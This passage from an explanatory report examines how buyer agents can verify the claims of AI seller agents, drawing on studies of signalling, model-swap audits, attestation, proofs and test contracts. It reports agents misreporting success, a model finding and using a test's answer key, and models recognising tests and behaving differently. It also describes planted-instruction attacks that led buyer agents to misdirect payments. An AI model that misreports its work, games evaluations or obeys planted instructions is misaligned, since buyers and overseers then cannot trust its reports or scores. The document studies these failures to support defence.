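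Models differed widely in other tests. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent solved 80.3% of them and never reported a failure. Its claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time, so they added almost no information beyond its overall success rate. The weaker agent solved 31.3% of the tasks but reported failure 142 times. Its claims of success were correct 44.9% of the time, which is poor but much better than its overall success rate.

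Claims of success were more informative in *CodeActionBench* (2026), in which models controlled a robot and watched the results through a camera. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 nearly always claimed success when they had succeeded. After a failure, Astra claimed success in 3 of 20 cases and Opus 5 in 13 of 38. Astra was about 6.5 times as likely to claim success after succeeding as after failing, and Opus 5 about 2.8 times. These claims may have been more informative because the camera showed the models whether the object had ended up in the right place.

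Training against false reports has not solved the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet 94% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading. Instructing agents to report every gap might help, but a seller agent's operator writes its instructions and may not want it to disclose problems.

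Asking an agent, or another copy of it, to check its answer is a weak safeguard. On one task in the study by Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in only one of 32 attempts but judged 31 of the 32 successful. Some models also favour their own work. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own programs 23 points higher than those of another company's model, although Gemini 3 Pro preferred GPT's programs. Mittal argues that even a vote among several agents helps less than it seems to, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

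### Lies, mistakes and claims about safety

A large enough penalty could deter an operator from claiming 92% accuracy on its contract-review agent's card when it knows the agent is right 55% of the time. A penalty does less to stop an operator who sincerely believes the false figure, perhaps because the agent supplied it. The buyer can't tell from the card whether the operator knows the figure is false.

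The false reports that Smyth and colleagues found are harder to classify. The agent contradicted its own record, which it had available, and that looks more like a lie than a bad forecast does. But the researchers defined overclaiming without reference to intent, and their experiment could not show what caused it. They suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because the people or programs grading them often can't see whether the agent did the work. If so, an agent can mislead a buyer even if neither it nor its operator intends to.

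Safety claims are harder to believe than ability claims. An operator can measure how often an agent reviews ordinary contracts correctly, but can't test whether it will resist planted instructions that attackers haven't written yet. The agent's opinion of its own safety is particularly unhelpful, since an agent that has followed such an instruction may then give whatever assurances the attacker wants.

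A buyer agent that asks "Will you keep this private?" learns very little from a "yes", even if the seller agent is competent and doesn't want to deceive. The seller agent might truthfully say that it sent the contract to nobody, while the operator's server kept a copy it doesn't know about. And an agent that reports reading files it never opened could just as easily report deleting files it kept.

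### How buyer agents react to unsupported claims

A buyer agent that reasoned as the signalling models assume would ignore claims that any seller can easily make. Three experiments from 2025 tested whether language models ignore such claims.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered a model two software tools that were identical except for a sentence added to one tool's description. They presented each pair in both orders, because models tend to pick whatever comes first. When the added sentence claimed that the tool was the best for the job and urged the model to use it, GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78% of cases and the original in 11%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, behaved in much the same way.

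Softer claims also worked on GPT-4.1, which used a tool 9% to 44% more often when the tool's description mentioned a famous company or person. Claiming 10,000 users increased the tool's use by 25%, and claiming 10 million increased it by only 27%. Neither kind of claim had much effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

The two tools were identical, so the model lost nothing by believing the boast, and the experiment doesn't show that it would choose a worse tool over a better one. But one free sentence got a tool about seven times as much use as its rival, and any seller, reliable or not, could gain from the same kind of boast.

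Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied badges in a mock online shop. A model saw eight products on a page and had to buy one. Across thousands of such pages, the researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, so a badge in this shop said nothing about quality. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product *j* has a score *U_j* and the probability of choosing it is

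exp(*U_j*) / (sum of exp(*U_k*) over all eight products).

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.9. The badge raised a 10% chance of selection to 24% with Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each unit increase in the logarithm of the price lowered Sonnet 4's score by 1.62, so the badge offset a price increase of exp(1.06/1.62) − 1, or about 92%. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances with all three models.

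Trusting an "Overall Pick" badge can be reasonable. In a real shop the platform awards it, presumably for some reason, and the models couldn't have known that these badges were random. But the seller writes the whole Agent Card, so a buyer agent that carried over its habits from shopping sites would wrongly trust the seller as if it were the platform.

Allouah and colleagues also let an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to AI buyers, without inventing any features. This made no clear difference in three-quarters of the tests, but in the rest it produced large gains, up to 24 percentage points of market share. Different models also favoured different products and positions, and an update to one model noticeably changed what it bought. A seller could therefore sell more by writing for whichever model most buyers currently use, without improving its product.

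*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, reports the experiment most relevant to invented credentials. In its simulated market, buyer agents ordered from restaurants or hired building contractors, and seller agents answered their questions. Some sellers added false awards and certificates to their descriptions. Others invented customer reviews and popularity figures, tried to frighten buyers away from competitors, or planted instructions for the buyer's model.

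Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although planted instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid dishonest sellers more when those sellers invented credentials or reviews. When a seller planted instructions, the more vulnerable models, which included GPT-4o, often sent that seller all their payments.

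GPT-4.1 resisted most manipulation in the simulated market but was swayed by a single boastful sentence in the tool experiment. The two results may be compatible. In the market, a buyer agent had a customer's specific requirements to meet and could ask sellers about them, whereas the tools differed only in their descriptions. A claim may matter most when the buyer has no other basis for choosing, as when it faces a registry full of similar contract-review cards.

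The market experiment also doesn't show why Sonnet 4.5 resisted. It may have recognised that the credentials were unsupported, or it may pay little attention to any credentials. The experiment didn't include a genuine one to test this. Ignoring all credentials would protect a buyer agent from forgeries but also prevent it from benefiting from genuine credentials.

Buyer agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This habit would undermine any signal, because honest evidence of quality doesn't help a seller if the buyer has already paid a faster one.

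All of these buyers were models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be harder to fool. The Agent Card survey's judges included more recent models, and the best of them caught most of the manipulation. But those models had explicit instructions to look for it. A buyer agent told to find a contract reviewer quickly may not look as hard.

### When free statements are informative

Some of what a seller says about itself for free still deserves belief, most clearly when it admits a weakness. An agent gives up money or praise when it says that it has never handled Japanese contracts, or that it read only the first forty pages. An unreliable agent that wants to look reliable has no reason to invent such a statement.

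The tests support this. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, reviews that admitted a gap missed 77% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 45% for all other reviews together. Part of the difference arose because admissions were especially common in reviews of mathematical proofs, where defects were harder to spot. Even so, a buyer that received such an admission would have been right to look for a second reviewer. A refusal is similarly useful, because the buyer can take the job elsewhere before paying.

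This reasoning has limits, because a seller might confess to a trivial fault to seem honest about everything else. Buyers could also destroy the signal by refusing to hire any agent that admits to leaving pages unread, since operators would then instruct their agents not to mention unread pages.

A seller's statements are also more believable when the seller would share the loss from a bad match. For example, a company that runs both the buyer agent and the seller agent gains nothing by having one exaggerate to the other. Many of the linked payments that Ling and colleagues traced may be between agents run by the same company. When the two sides share losses in this way, buyers can use the Agent Card to find the agent that suits each task, which seems to be its intended purpose.

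Shared interests remove the motive to lie, but they don't improve an agent's knowledge of itself. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming jobs, which the models could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1, and the researchers chose the jobs so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that knew its own abilities would have earned an average of 50 cents per offer by accepting only the jobs it could solve. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly everything and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which ones it could solve. The models chose sensibly given their beliefs about their own abilities, but those beliefs were too optimistic.

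The law can also make claims more credible by penalizing false ones, though such claims are then no longer cheap talk in the strict sense. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

Whether such penalties deter false claims depends on how often false claims are penalized. On the larger contract in the running example, a seller that passes as reliable earns an extra $37. If only one false claim in a hundred leads to a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $3,700 per contract to make lying unprofitable. The penalty also has to be for false claims, not wrong reviews, because an honest agent that is right 92% of the time still gets 8% of its reviews wrong.

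Legal penalties therefore give precise claims an advantage over vague ones. A court would struggle to decide whether "reliable contract review" was false, but it could check whether an agent scored 92% on a named test on a given date. A buyer agent should give more weight to the precise claim, but only if a court can reach the operator who made it. This is doubtful for most agents in the public registries, since Hodge found that few of them declare an owner.

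## Proof that the other side can check

An operator can write "92% accurate" on an Agent Card for free, but an agent that is right 55% of the time can't produce a genuine record of scoring 92% on a long test, however much its operator would pay. Such a record is a form of verifiable disclosure, because the operator can withhold it but can't fake it.

An unreliable seller cannot produce such evidence at any price, so its cost to that seller in the separating condition is infinite. The evidence therefore still distinguishes reliable sellers from unreliable ones however many buyers see it, unlike the $50 exam badge.

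### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that nearly all sellers who can prove their quality for free will do so, including the mediocre ones. Suppose contract reviewers come in five equally common grades, right 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% of the time, and each can prove its grade for free. On the larger contract, where a correct review is worth $100, buyers will pay $1 for each percentage point of accuracy.

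1. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay the average, $75. The 85% and 95% sellers can earn more by proving their grades, so they do.
2. Silent sellers now come only from the bottom three grades, and buyers pay them $65. The 75% sellers therefore prove theirs.
3. Buyers now pay silent sellers $60, so the 65% sellers disclose too.
4. Only the 55% sellers are left, and buyers pay anyone who stays silent $55.

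Buyers end up knowing every seller's grade, although no law forced sellers to reveal it. The argument depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from sellers' silence at each step.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not misreport it. The sender earned more when the other player, the receiver, guessed a high number, and the receiver earned more by guessing accurately. In theory, silence should always lead to a guess of 1. Instead, senders revealed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. The senders who hid their numbers had, on average, correctly predicted how receivers would react.

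The guessers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. A buyer of contract reviews is in a similar position because it often never learns whether a review was right.

The argument also assumes that every reliable seller has proof to show. Suppose that only 30% of reliable contract reviewers have it, because the rest never paid for a proper test. Silent sellers then include 70% of the reliable ones and all of the unreliable ones. If the two types are equally common overall, a silent seller has a 41% chance of being reliable, and silence should lower the price buyers pay only slightly, from $73.50 to about $70.

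### What the makers of deployed agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of public documents on 30 widely used general-purpose agents, as of the end of 2025. The search found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and nothing about third-party testing for 23. It covered eight kinds of safety information for each agent and found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information of all eight kinds. Developers published capability scores somewhat more often, for nine of the agents.

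Much of the existing safety evidence concerns the underlying model. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself, although an agent's tools, memory and instructions can create risks that the model alone doesn't have. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer complains that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by covering only the model.

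Six of the 30 agents supported A2A, and all six were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. That category was also missing the most safety information, at 66%. The index leaves out specialised products such as legal-analysis agents, so it gives no direct evidence about contract reviewers.

A gap in the index means that the researchers found nothing public, though the developer may still have run tests. A buyer that treated a gap as proof of poor safety would have to reject 25 of the 30 agents, including products from some of the largest software companies. With so many gaps, a buyer can infer little about an agent's safety from any one of them. Developers have little reason to be the first to publish unflattering results, since customers don't seem to punish those who publish none.

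### Test records that anyone can run again

The simplest checkable evidence of an agent's ability is a test record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. In Mittal's proposal, a tester signs a full transcript that names the public benchmark and the random seed, the number that fixes any random choices. Anyone who doubts the transcript can run the test again, so less depends on the tester's judgment. Mittal would also put the transcripts in a public log that nobody can edit, like the logs already used for the certificates that identify websites. Browser makers adopted those logs after some certificate issuers proved untrustworthy.

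A buyer agent can rerun a few of the test's questions instead of all of them, and the threat of such a check deters fabrication. But Mittal concedes that a log won't show whether the tester chose flattering questions. Some abilities are also expensive to retest, so buyers have to trust the tester. Contract review may be one of them, because a lawyer has to write the correct answers before software can grade anything.

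The record also describes the agent that took the test, which may not be the agent that later reads the buyer's contract.

### Swapping the model behind the card

Some sellers of AI models appear to substitute cheaper ones. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to customers in countries the developers don't serve. They tested 24 model offerings from three popular resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which identifies a model from the way it answers set questions, and three more gave answers noticeably unlike the official model's.

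Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. That drop is larger than the gap between a reliable contract reviewer and an unreliable one. A failed fingerprint check is strong evidence of a swap but doesn't prove it. These resellers also aren't typical of the industry, since they break the model developers' terms of service and 15 of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified had no transparent owner.

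Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the main ways a customer could detect a model swap. They concentrated on quantised models, which are copies that cost less to run because their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are less precise. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style could not tell a quantised copy from the original, although the same method separates unrelated models about 98% of the time. Asking the model what it was didn't help. A statistical comparison of many answers detected some quantised copies, but it did no better than chance when the provider used the copy for only 20% of requests.

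A stronger method compares the probabilities that the model assigned to each word it wrote with those from the genuine model. But many providers don't publish these probabilities, and the customer needs its own copy of the genuine model.

The swaps that are hardest to detect may do the least harm. A quantised copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge exam, compared with 78.2% for the original. A buyer would lose little from that swap, unless the copy was much worse at a specialised task such as reading contracts.

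Replacing the whole model with a different one has become much easier to detect. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to pick from a short list of options such as numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. They used 250 requests per audit and tested all 240 possible swaps among 16 models. For the four models they examined most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

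A dishonest provider could defeat this audit by recognising its short, unusual questions and sending them to the genuine model. The audit can also raise a false alarm when the provider has only changed its hidden instructions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a similar problem with another audit, which flagged 78% of model swaps and only 8% of small changes to a setting that controls randomness, but also flagged 61% of changes in how much reasoning the same model did. A buyer may well want to know about changes in reasoning, though, because an operator can save money on a job by cutting back on it.

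These audits suit a customer buying access to a named model. They are harder to use when buying a contract review, because the Agent Card need not name a model and there is no official copy of the seller's agent to compare with. The buyer agent could instead compare the seller's answers today with those from last month. This might reveal drift, a change in an agent's behaviour over time. Drift can occur without any dishonesty. If the operator rents its model, the provider may update it or reroute requests at busy times without the operator knowing.

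### Proof of which program is running

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software is running on a distant machine. It relies on an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false content. Their system works as follows:

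1. The operator loads a public program containing the guardrail into the enclave. The hardware computes the program's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program loads the operator's private agent, whose instructions stay secret.
3. The agent answers the buyer's request, and the program applies the guardrail.
4. The hardware signs a document containing the program's hash and a hash of the request and answer.
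5. The buyer computes both hashes itself and checks that they match the signed ones.

The researchers tried to cheat by changing the guardrail, the signed document or the answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts. Answers took about a third longer than on an ordinary server. The server cost 18 times as much as a basic one, but only 19 cents an hour. Running the language model itself in an enclave can add proportionally less overhead. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%.

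The buyer has to trust whoever makes the hardware or runs the cloud service. It also has to check how much of the agent is inside the enclave. In the guardrail experiment, the language models ran outside the enclave, and the program called them over the internet. The signed document proved that the program had requested a particular model, but the buyer still had to trust the outside service to supply it.

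Even a perfect attestation would have proved little about safety here. In the researchers' tests, the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest operator could also study the public filter and design an agent to get past it. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn operators not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

Attestation is better suited to the buyer's worry about confidentiality. Ordinary code determines whether a program stores a contract or sends it to someone else, and an expert can read that code. Allen and colleagues explain that an enclave can also keep outsiders from seeing the data it processes. If the buyer encrypts the contract so that only the enclave can open it, and the public program has no way to send it out, the operator never sees the text. The guardrail system doesn't offer this, because its designers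 assumed that the operator could read every message.

### Proof that a model wrote the answer

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, and it doesn't rely on special hardware. The operator publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights, then records every step of the model's calculation and turns the steps into equations. The verifier checks these equations at random points, where a false step would almost certainly show up. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

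These proofs used to be impractical for all but small models, but generating them has quickly become faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the time taken by an older system, zkLLM, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measures a proof for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. Solberg (2026) presents a much faster system in *Sable* and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

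| System | Model | Text covered | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | one model run | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens at a time | about 111 tokens per second, in batches |

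A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the answer, but costs only 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At the same GPU price, a proof for a contract four times as long would cost about 28 cents. That would add little to the price of a $10 review, but it would be far too much for most of today's x402 payments, which are for less than 10 cents.

Sable is not zero-knowledge, and an operator who used it with a secret model would reveal the weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token per proof, and it can't show whether the operator cut an answer short. Both systems require the operator to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The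 whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to keep ordinary arithmetic by checking random samples of the calculation. But under the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Song chose this limit to catch cruder cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model. Lowering the limit on skipped computation to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. In a test on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, a proof took 450 seconds.

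The main obstacle for most seller agents is that their operators don't run the models themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents in their index depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An operator that rents one of these models has no access to the weights, so the model's provider would have to produce the proof for each answer.

### From "this program ran" to "this program behaves well"

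Attestation and cryptographic proofs both establish that a certain program turned a certain input into a certain output. Allen and colleagues separate this from the question of whether the program does what its user intended. For example, the buyer of a contract review wants to know which party must compensate the other. An unreliable model can mix up the parties while running exactly as advertised, and the operator can then attach a valid proof to the wrong answer. If the agent looked up a statute, a further proof could show which website the text came from, but not that the text was correct.

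Hu and Rong likewise note that proofs work only for tasks that someone can specify precisely enough to check. A buyer can specify "use this model" exactly, but nobody knows how to write "review this contract correctly" as an equation. Hu and Rong add that proofs don't directly deal with an agent that has the wrong goals.

Proof of execution becomes much more useful when the buyer also has a test record for the same program. Suppose an agent scored 92% on a long contract-review test inside an enclave, and the buyer's review comes with the same hash as the test result. The hash covers the model, the instructions and the tools, so the operator can't have taken the test with a strong model and then served a cheap one. Jin, Duan and colleagues mention earlier work on "attestable audits", which tie a safety audit to the running model in a similar way.

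The test then becomes the weakest point. A hash guarantees that the agent at work is the one that was tested, but the test contracts may be easier than the buyer's or contain no planted instructions. An agent that obeys every instruction hidden in an annex could pass such a test, and its hash would still match when it worked on the buyer's contracts.

### Agents that can read each other's code

An operator could go further and publish the entire agent. Buyers could then test their own copy as often as they liked, without the operator recognising the questions, and could check its instructions for anything suspicious. Few operators do this. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 agents were fully closed, while the operators of the other seven published the software around the model. Publishing an agent lets competitors copy it and attackers practise on it. It also doesn't prove that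 the operator's server runs the published version, so buyers still need attestation or have to run their own copy.

In theory, agents that can read each other's code could cooperate even if they will never meet again. Suppose that two agents each review a $100 contract for the other, and that neither can check the work. Each can use a strong model that costs $8 and delivers $92 of value to the other side, or a weak one that costs $2 and delivers $55:

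| | Other agent uses the strong model | Other agent uses the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| **This agent uses the strong model** | earns $84 | earns $47 |
| **This agent uses the weak model** | earns $90 | earns $53 |

Each agent earns $6 more with the weak model, whatever the other does, so both use it and earn $53 each, although they could have earned $84 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory.

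In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let the players submit programs that read each other's code before acting. Here, each operator could submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, use the strong model; otherwise use the weak one". If both do so, both earn $84. If one operator changes its program to cheat, the other's program uses the weak model, and the cheater earns at most $53. Neither operator can gain by changing its program, so cooperation is stable without reputation, a court or a second meeting.

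The rule is brittle, because two honest programs that differ by a single character will refuse to cooperate. Later theorists designed programs that try to prove how the other will behave instead of comparing its code with their own letter by letter. This only works if someone can work out what a program will do by reading its code.

Language models don't meet this requirement. The code that runs a model is fairly short, and the model's answers depend almost entirely on its billions of weights. Researchers can sometimes identify what parts of a network do, but neither they nor another agent could read the weights and conclude that a model will never confuse the two parties to a contract or follow a planted instruction. Two agents could still compare hashes to check that they have identical weights and instructions, which is enough for Tennenholtz's original rule. But a buyer usually hires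 a seller to do something the buyer can't, so the two will rarely be identical.

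## Tests set by the buyer

A buyer agent can judge a seller by its behaviour, even though it can't learn much from the seller's weights. For example, it can send the seller tasks whose answers it already knows. Economists call this screening, where the side that lacks information sets a test or makes an offer and learns from the other side's response. In signalling, by contrast, the seller chooses what evidence to show, and will choose whatever flatters it.

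Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the best-known case in 1976. An insurer can't see which customers are accident-prone, so it offers full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. Careful customers expect few claims and take partial cover, while accident-prone customers find full cover worth paying for. Mittal applies the idea to agents using a test that computer scientists call a challenge, or canary. Before handing over the real contract, the buyer agent sends a test contract for which it already has the correct review.

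### Five contracts with known answers

Suppose the buyer agent sends five such contracts and hires the seller only if all five reviews are right. A reliable seller passes 0.92⁵ ≈ 66% of the time and an unreliable one 0.55⁵ ≈ 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 13, so a pass raises the buyer's confidence that the seller is reliable from 50% to 93%.

According to Mittal, screening takes at most one extra call for each new pairing of seller and task. One call is too few for contract review, because even an unreliable seller reviews a single contract correctly more than half the time.

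| Test contracts | Mistakes allowed | Reliable sellers that pass | Unreliable sellers that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 92% | 55% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 5 | 0 | 66% | 5% | 13 | 93% |
| 5 | 1 | 95% | 26% | 3.7 | 79% |
| 20 | 4 | 98% | 2% | 52 | 98% |

The strict five-contract test rejects a third of the reliable sellers. Allowing one mistake keeps nearly all of them but admits a quarter of the unreliable ones. Only a longer test does well at both accepting reliable sellers and rejecting unreliable ones.

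These figures assume that the test contracts are as hard as the real one and that a seller's errors are independent. If the test contracts were easier, so that reliable sellers reviewed 98% of them correctly and unreliable sellers 80%, the likelihood ratio of five correct reviews would drop from 13 to under 3.

A seller agent may also reach the right answer without doing the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in every one of its own capability tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research test it was taking, then found the answer key and used it. A buyer agent should therefore avoid test contracts that anyone has published with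 commentary.

### Failures too rare to catch

Ability tests work because an unreliable reviewer fails often. An agent that leaks a client's document once in every thousand jobs, however, would get through 300 tests without a leak 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If the buyer initially thought the seller equally likely to leak at this rate or never leak, 300 clean tests would make it only 57% confident that the seller never leaks.

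To rule out a leak rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence, the buyer needs enough tests that an agent with that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 3,000 tests, and the agent must pass every one. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is three divided by the failure rate. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure that occurs 0.003% of the time.

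At $7.35 for a small review, 3,000 tests would cost about $22,000. But the risk is too large to ignore. If a leaked contract does $50,000 of damage, a leak rate of one in a thousand costs the buyer $50 per job on average, more than half the $92 that a reliable review of the larger contract is worth. The 3,000 tests are also enough only if the buyer notices every leak. If it notices one in ten, it needs about 30,000.

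Large AI companies face the same limit even with far more data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A trial of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

Some safety failures are rare only because their triggers are rare, and these are much easier to test for. For example, an agent that obeys every planted instruction will fail the first contract in which the buyer plants a harmless instruction. Williams and colleagues suggest a related method for rare failures, oversampling the situations likely to cause them and correcting the estimate afterwards. But a buyer can only test for triggers it thinks of. If the operator decides one day to sell its clients' documents, nothing in a test contract would have triggered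 that decision.

### Sellers that recognise a test

This arithmetic holds only if the seller treats test contracts like any others. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving.

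An operator could do the same with a contract reviewer, using the strong model for anything that looks like a test and the cheap one for everything else. If the operator recognised half of the test contracts, its agent would pass the five-contract test 21% of the time instead of 5%, and a pass would leave the buyer only 75% confident. If the operator recognised all of them, the buyer would learn nothing from a pass.

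With language models, this can happen without any plan by the operator, because the model itself may recognise a test. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this in 2025, asking nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Scores reached 83% overall and 95% for transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 50%. On their own newer set of transcripts, Li and colleagues found scores from 76% to 89% across twelve models. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

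A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic researchers who looked inside a model for signs that it took its task to be a test. The signs appeared in about 26% of the problems in one coding test and 16% of a test of destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. Models' outputs mention a possible test less often. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, gives a rate of about 9% for such mentions in one set of tests.

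Models' awareness of being tested seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, recognition of a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheaper models show this awareness too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost none to nearly the level of US models within months. The models include Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

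It is much less clear how recognising a test affects behaviour. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card estimates neither the size nor the direction of the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that peralice calls very tentative. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it).

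*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. A model that misjudges what the tester wants can therefore look less safe than it is.

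So a buyer can't correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every test score. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that averaging over more tests doesn't help either. To apply their construction to the contract reviewers, suppose half the contracts in a trial look like tests and half look like real orders. A seller that is right 92% of the time on the first half and 55% on the second scores 73.5%, the same as a seller that is right 73.5% of the time on both. The buyer has to score the two halves separately to tell these sellers apart.

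### Tests that look like ordinary work

The obvious remedy is to build tests from real work. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a different model write a new one. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.12% of these replayed conversations, about the same as the 5.38% for real traffic. For the kinds of misbehaviour that changed most between one model and the next, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts.

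Realistic tests are possible for agents too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. AISI reports that none could reliably tell the simulation from records of real use, although some could pick out other tests when asked.

Outsiders usually have no real traffic to replay. Sheahan and Carroll tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, and it predicted the rates of most ordinary failures to within a factor of about three. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tool use, than for the rest.

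A company that buys contract reviews is better placed than most outsiders to test an agent, because it has old contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed. With the names and figures changed, these make good tests. They look like real orders because they come from real work, and the company doesn't need to simulate a network of tools, since a review requires only the document.

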